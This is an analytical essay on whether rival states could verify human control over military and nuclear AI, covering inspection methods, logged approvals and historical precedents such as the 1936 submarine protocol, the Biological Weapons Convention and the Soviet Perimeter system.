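During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with arms agreements partly by counting weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bombers, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). It capped the number of nuclear weapons each side deployed, which is much easier to check than whether a human or an AI makes a decision.

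Satellites can count missile silos, which take months to build, but they can't detect what software a launcher runs. After an inspection, an engineer could change a setting from "human approval required" to "human approval optional" in a few seconds, without changing how the launcher looks. An engineer could also show inspectors one version of a program and install another.

Advice is even harder to detect because it leaves no outward trace. If a general moves a division to the border, satellite images can show the tanks but not whether the idea was his own, a staff officer's or an AI system's. Even a complete record of his conversation with the system would not prove how much its advice influenced him.

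Response times can show that a human didn't make a decision, but not that one did. If a battery fires two seconds after an aircraft crosses a border, no human can have considered that particular shot. If it fires after two minutes, a human may have considered it, or somebody may have programmed the system to wait. A government could disguise delegation simply by adding a delay, although in fast combat it would then lose much of the advantage it sought by cheating.

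Governments also haven't agreed on what they would be checking. Mennesson and Harjani observe that governments have yet to define human control or oversight, and that nuclear states are very reluctant to reveal how their command systems work. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. These might specify how many people must approve a launch, what information they must have besides the AI's output, and how much time they must have to decide.

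#### What rivals could do

The least demanding remedy is in resolution 80/23, which calls for nuclear powers to publish their policies and tell other countries how they apply them. Legislators, journalists and officers at home can hold their government to a published rule. But publication gives a foreign rival only weak evidence that the government will follow the rule, because a government planning to break it could publish it too. The resolution also lets states withhold whatever they think would harm national security, which could include nearly everything of interest about nuclear command.

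Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who want a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2013 that states keep evidence of human control for each attack. The military would record who approved the attack and what that person saw, then compute a short code from the record and store that code where it could not be secretly replaced. Any later change to the record would produce a different code, so the state could keep the record secret for years and still prove in a dispute that nobody had edited it.

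Inspectors could open a random sample of such records. If one attack in 50 lacked proper approval and the records showed this, inspectors who examined 50 records would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one such attack. But a recording of an officer pressing "approve" may not show whether he understood what he was approving. Inspectors would also need an independent way to learn which attacks had taken place, because the code can't reveal an attack that the military never recorded.

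Inspectors could test the quality of human control by slipping, say, 20 wrong recommendations into a military exercise and counting how many the officers rejected. The results would be better evidence of human control than a signature, though officers who knew that foreigners were watching would probably be more careful than usual. The military would also have a better reason to refuse, because a rival that learned which wrong recommendations its officers accept would know how to deceive them in a war.

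Limits on AI in nuclear launch would be easier to verify because there are relatively few places to check. Engineers could build a launch circuit that works only when two people turn physical keys, with no connection that would let software complete it. An inspector can trace a wire more easily than a large model's reasoning. Governments would still have to show a rival some of their most secret equipment, and inspectors who checked the keys would learn nothing about the advice that led the president to order the launch.

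People inside a government may be better at exposing violations than any of these devices. An engineer who knows that her ministry has removed a human check can tell a journalist or defect. This protection weakens as governments replace staff with AI, for the same reason that a coup becomes easier.

#### Demanding human control of a rival

A state can ask a rival to keep humans in control even if it cannot verify that the rival does, as the United States did in May 2024. Unusually, such a demand can appeal both to supporters of arms control, because human control reduces the risk of accidental war, and to nationalists, because the rival would have to give up speed. A state that limits its own use of AI also has a strong reason to make the demand, since it would get a concession in return for a limit it might have kept anyway.

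When a country calls for human control of military AI, its rival may suspect that a country that is behind wants to slow the leader down, or that a country that is ahead wants to preserve its lead. China had its own reason to agree to human control in 2024, since the Communist Party doesn't want machines commanding its forces, so the American request may not have caused the pledge.

A government that demands a limit from a rival is also more credible if its own law contains that limit. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American military as it adopts AI, Frudd reported, but neither has passed. China would learn more from a statute than from an interview, because Congress would have to repeal a statute in public. China still would not see the president's classified orders.

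As a first step short of a treaty, American and Chinese officers could also work together through scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. They could do this without revealing their software, and they might discover, for example, that each side's system treats the other's defensive alert as preparation for an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are few concrete scenarios of this kind so far. He also said that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime.

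### Three precedents

Governments have tried before to limit weapons in ways that made them less effective. Three cases are useful comparisons for AI because they separate the temptation to drop a limit from the difficulty of telling whether a rival has dropped it.

#### The submarine protocol of 1936

The London protocol of 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. A submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, unless it had resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another ship made them safe. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted the rules, Germany joined that November, and by 1939 more than 40 states had done so.

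A German submarine broke the protocol within hours of Britain's declaration of war on September 3, 1939, when it torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The submarine's commander had disobeyed his orders, apparently because he mistook the liner for an armed ship. German commanders then loosened the orders step by step, and in August 1940 Germany declared a zone around Britain where its submarines could sink ships freely. The United States, which had entered the First World War partly over German submarine attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

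The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them and rescue the people aboard failed because it took away the submarine's main advantage, concealment. A single gun on a merchant ship could sink a submarine that surfaced to give a warning, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Submarines also had no room for the people they were supposed to rescue. Everybody could tell when a ship had been sunk without warning, so verification wasn't the problem.

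After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches because of what the British and American navies had done. Both sides had stopped treating the rule as binding years earlier. The closest parallel in AI is a rule that an officer must check every target, even when the battle moves too fast for that. A rule that humans must authorise the war itself would restrict a military much less.

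#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It set up no inspection system. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, whose deaths the authorities blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris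 Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Weak verification made cheating possible. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, just as an AI system that plans hospital supplies can look like one that plans an invasion. Distrust may have been part of the motive, since former Soviet scientists have said their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too.

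A state that keeps to a limit does not necessarily lose when its rival cheats. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and the United States did not rebuild its arsenal even after it began to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. It could keep the limit because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would be of much military use. The Soviet Union spent a great deal on its secret programme and got no clear advantage from it, though the outcome could have been terrible if it had used the weapons.

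#### The Perimeter system

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered a response. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic retaliation system. They decided against it and built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and reportedly kept a small group of officers in the launch process.

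Leaders would activate the system in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether the officers' bunker had lost contact with the high command. If both conditions held, the officers could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman's sources included Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

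The Soviet Union reportedly kept those officers because designers and commanders feared giving a machine the final decision. No treaty required it to. Some accounts add that Perimeter, a partly automatic system, gave leaders more time and made them less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation was possible even if they died.

However, the officers may have had little real control. They would have been underground, cut off from their commanders and following a procedure that pointed towards launch. It is unclear whether they were meant to use their own judgement or simply follow the procedure. The evidence comes from a few former insiders. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders don't know how much of it has changed since.

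#### How far the cases go

A simple explanation fits all three outcomes, but that is weak evidence for it because the outcomes were already known. The explanation is that rivals drop a limit when it would deny them a decisive advantage in war, cheat on one when nobody can check, and keep humans in control when they are frightened enough of a machine's mistake. A fair test would be to predict the outcomes of other cases before examining them. These could include the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the limits on poison gas, which European armies mostly did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War.

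Three cases are also too few to show how often such limits last. If we count Perimeter as the one success and treat the cases as a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. But the cases are not a random sample, because people remember dramatic failures and secret doomsday machines better than uneventful agreements that worked. Only two of the three involved rivals making promises to each other, since Perimeter was not an agreement.

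The American record on biological weapons shows that a state does not have to drop a limit when its rival cheats, and the London submarine protocol shows that a limit can fail even when everyone can see violations. But these two cases and Perimeter all concerned weapons and the people who operated them, rather than advice, so they offer very little guidance on whether two governments could stop their ministers from simply doing what an AI adviser tells them.
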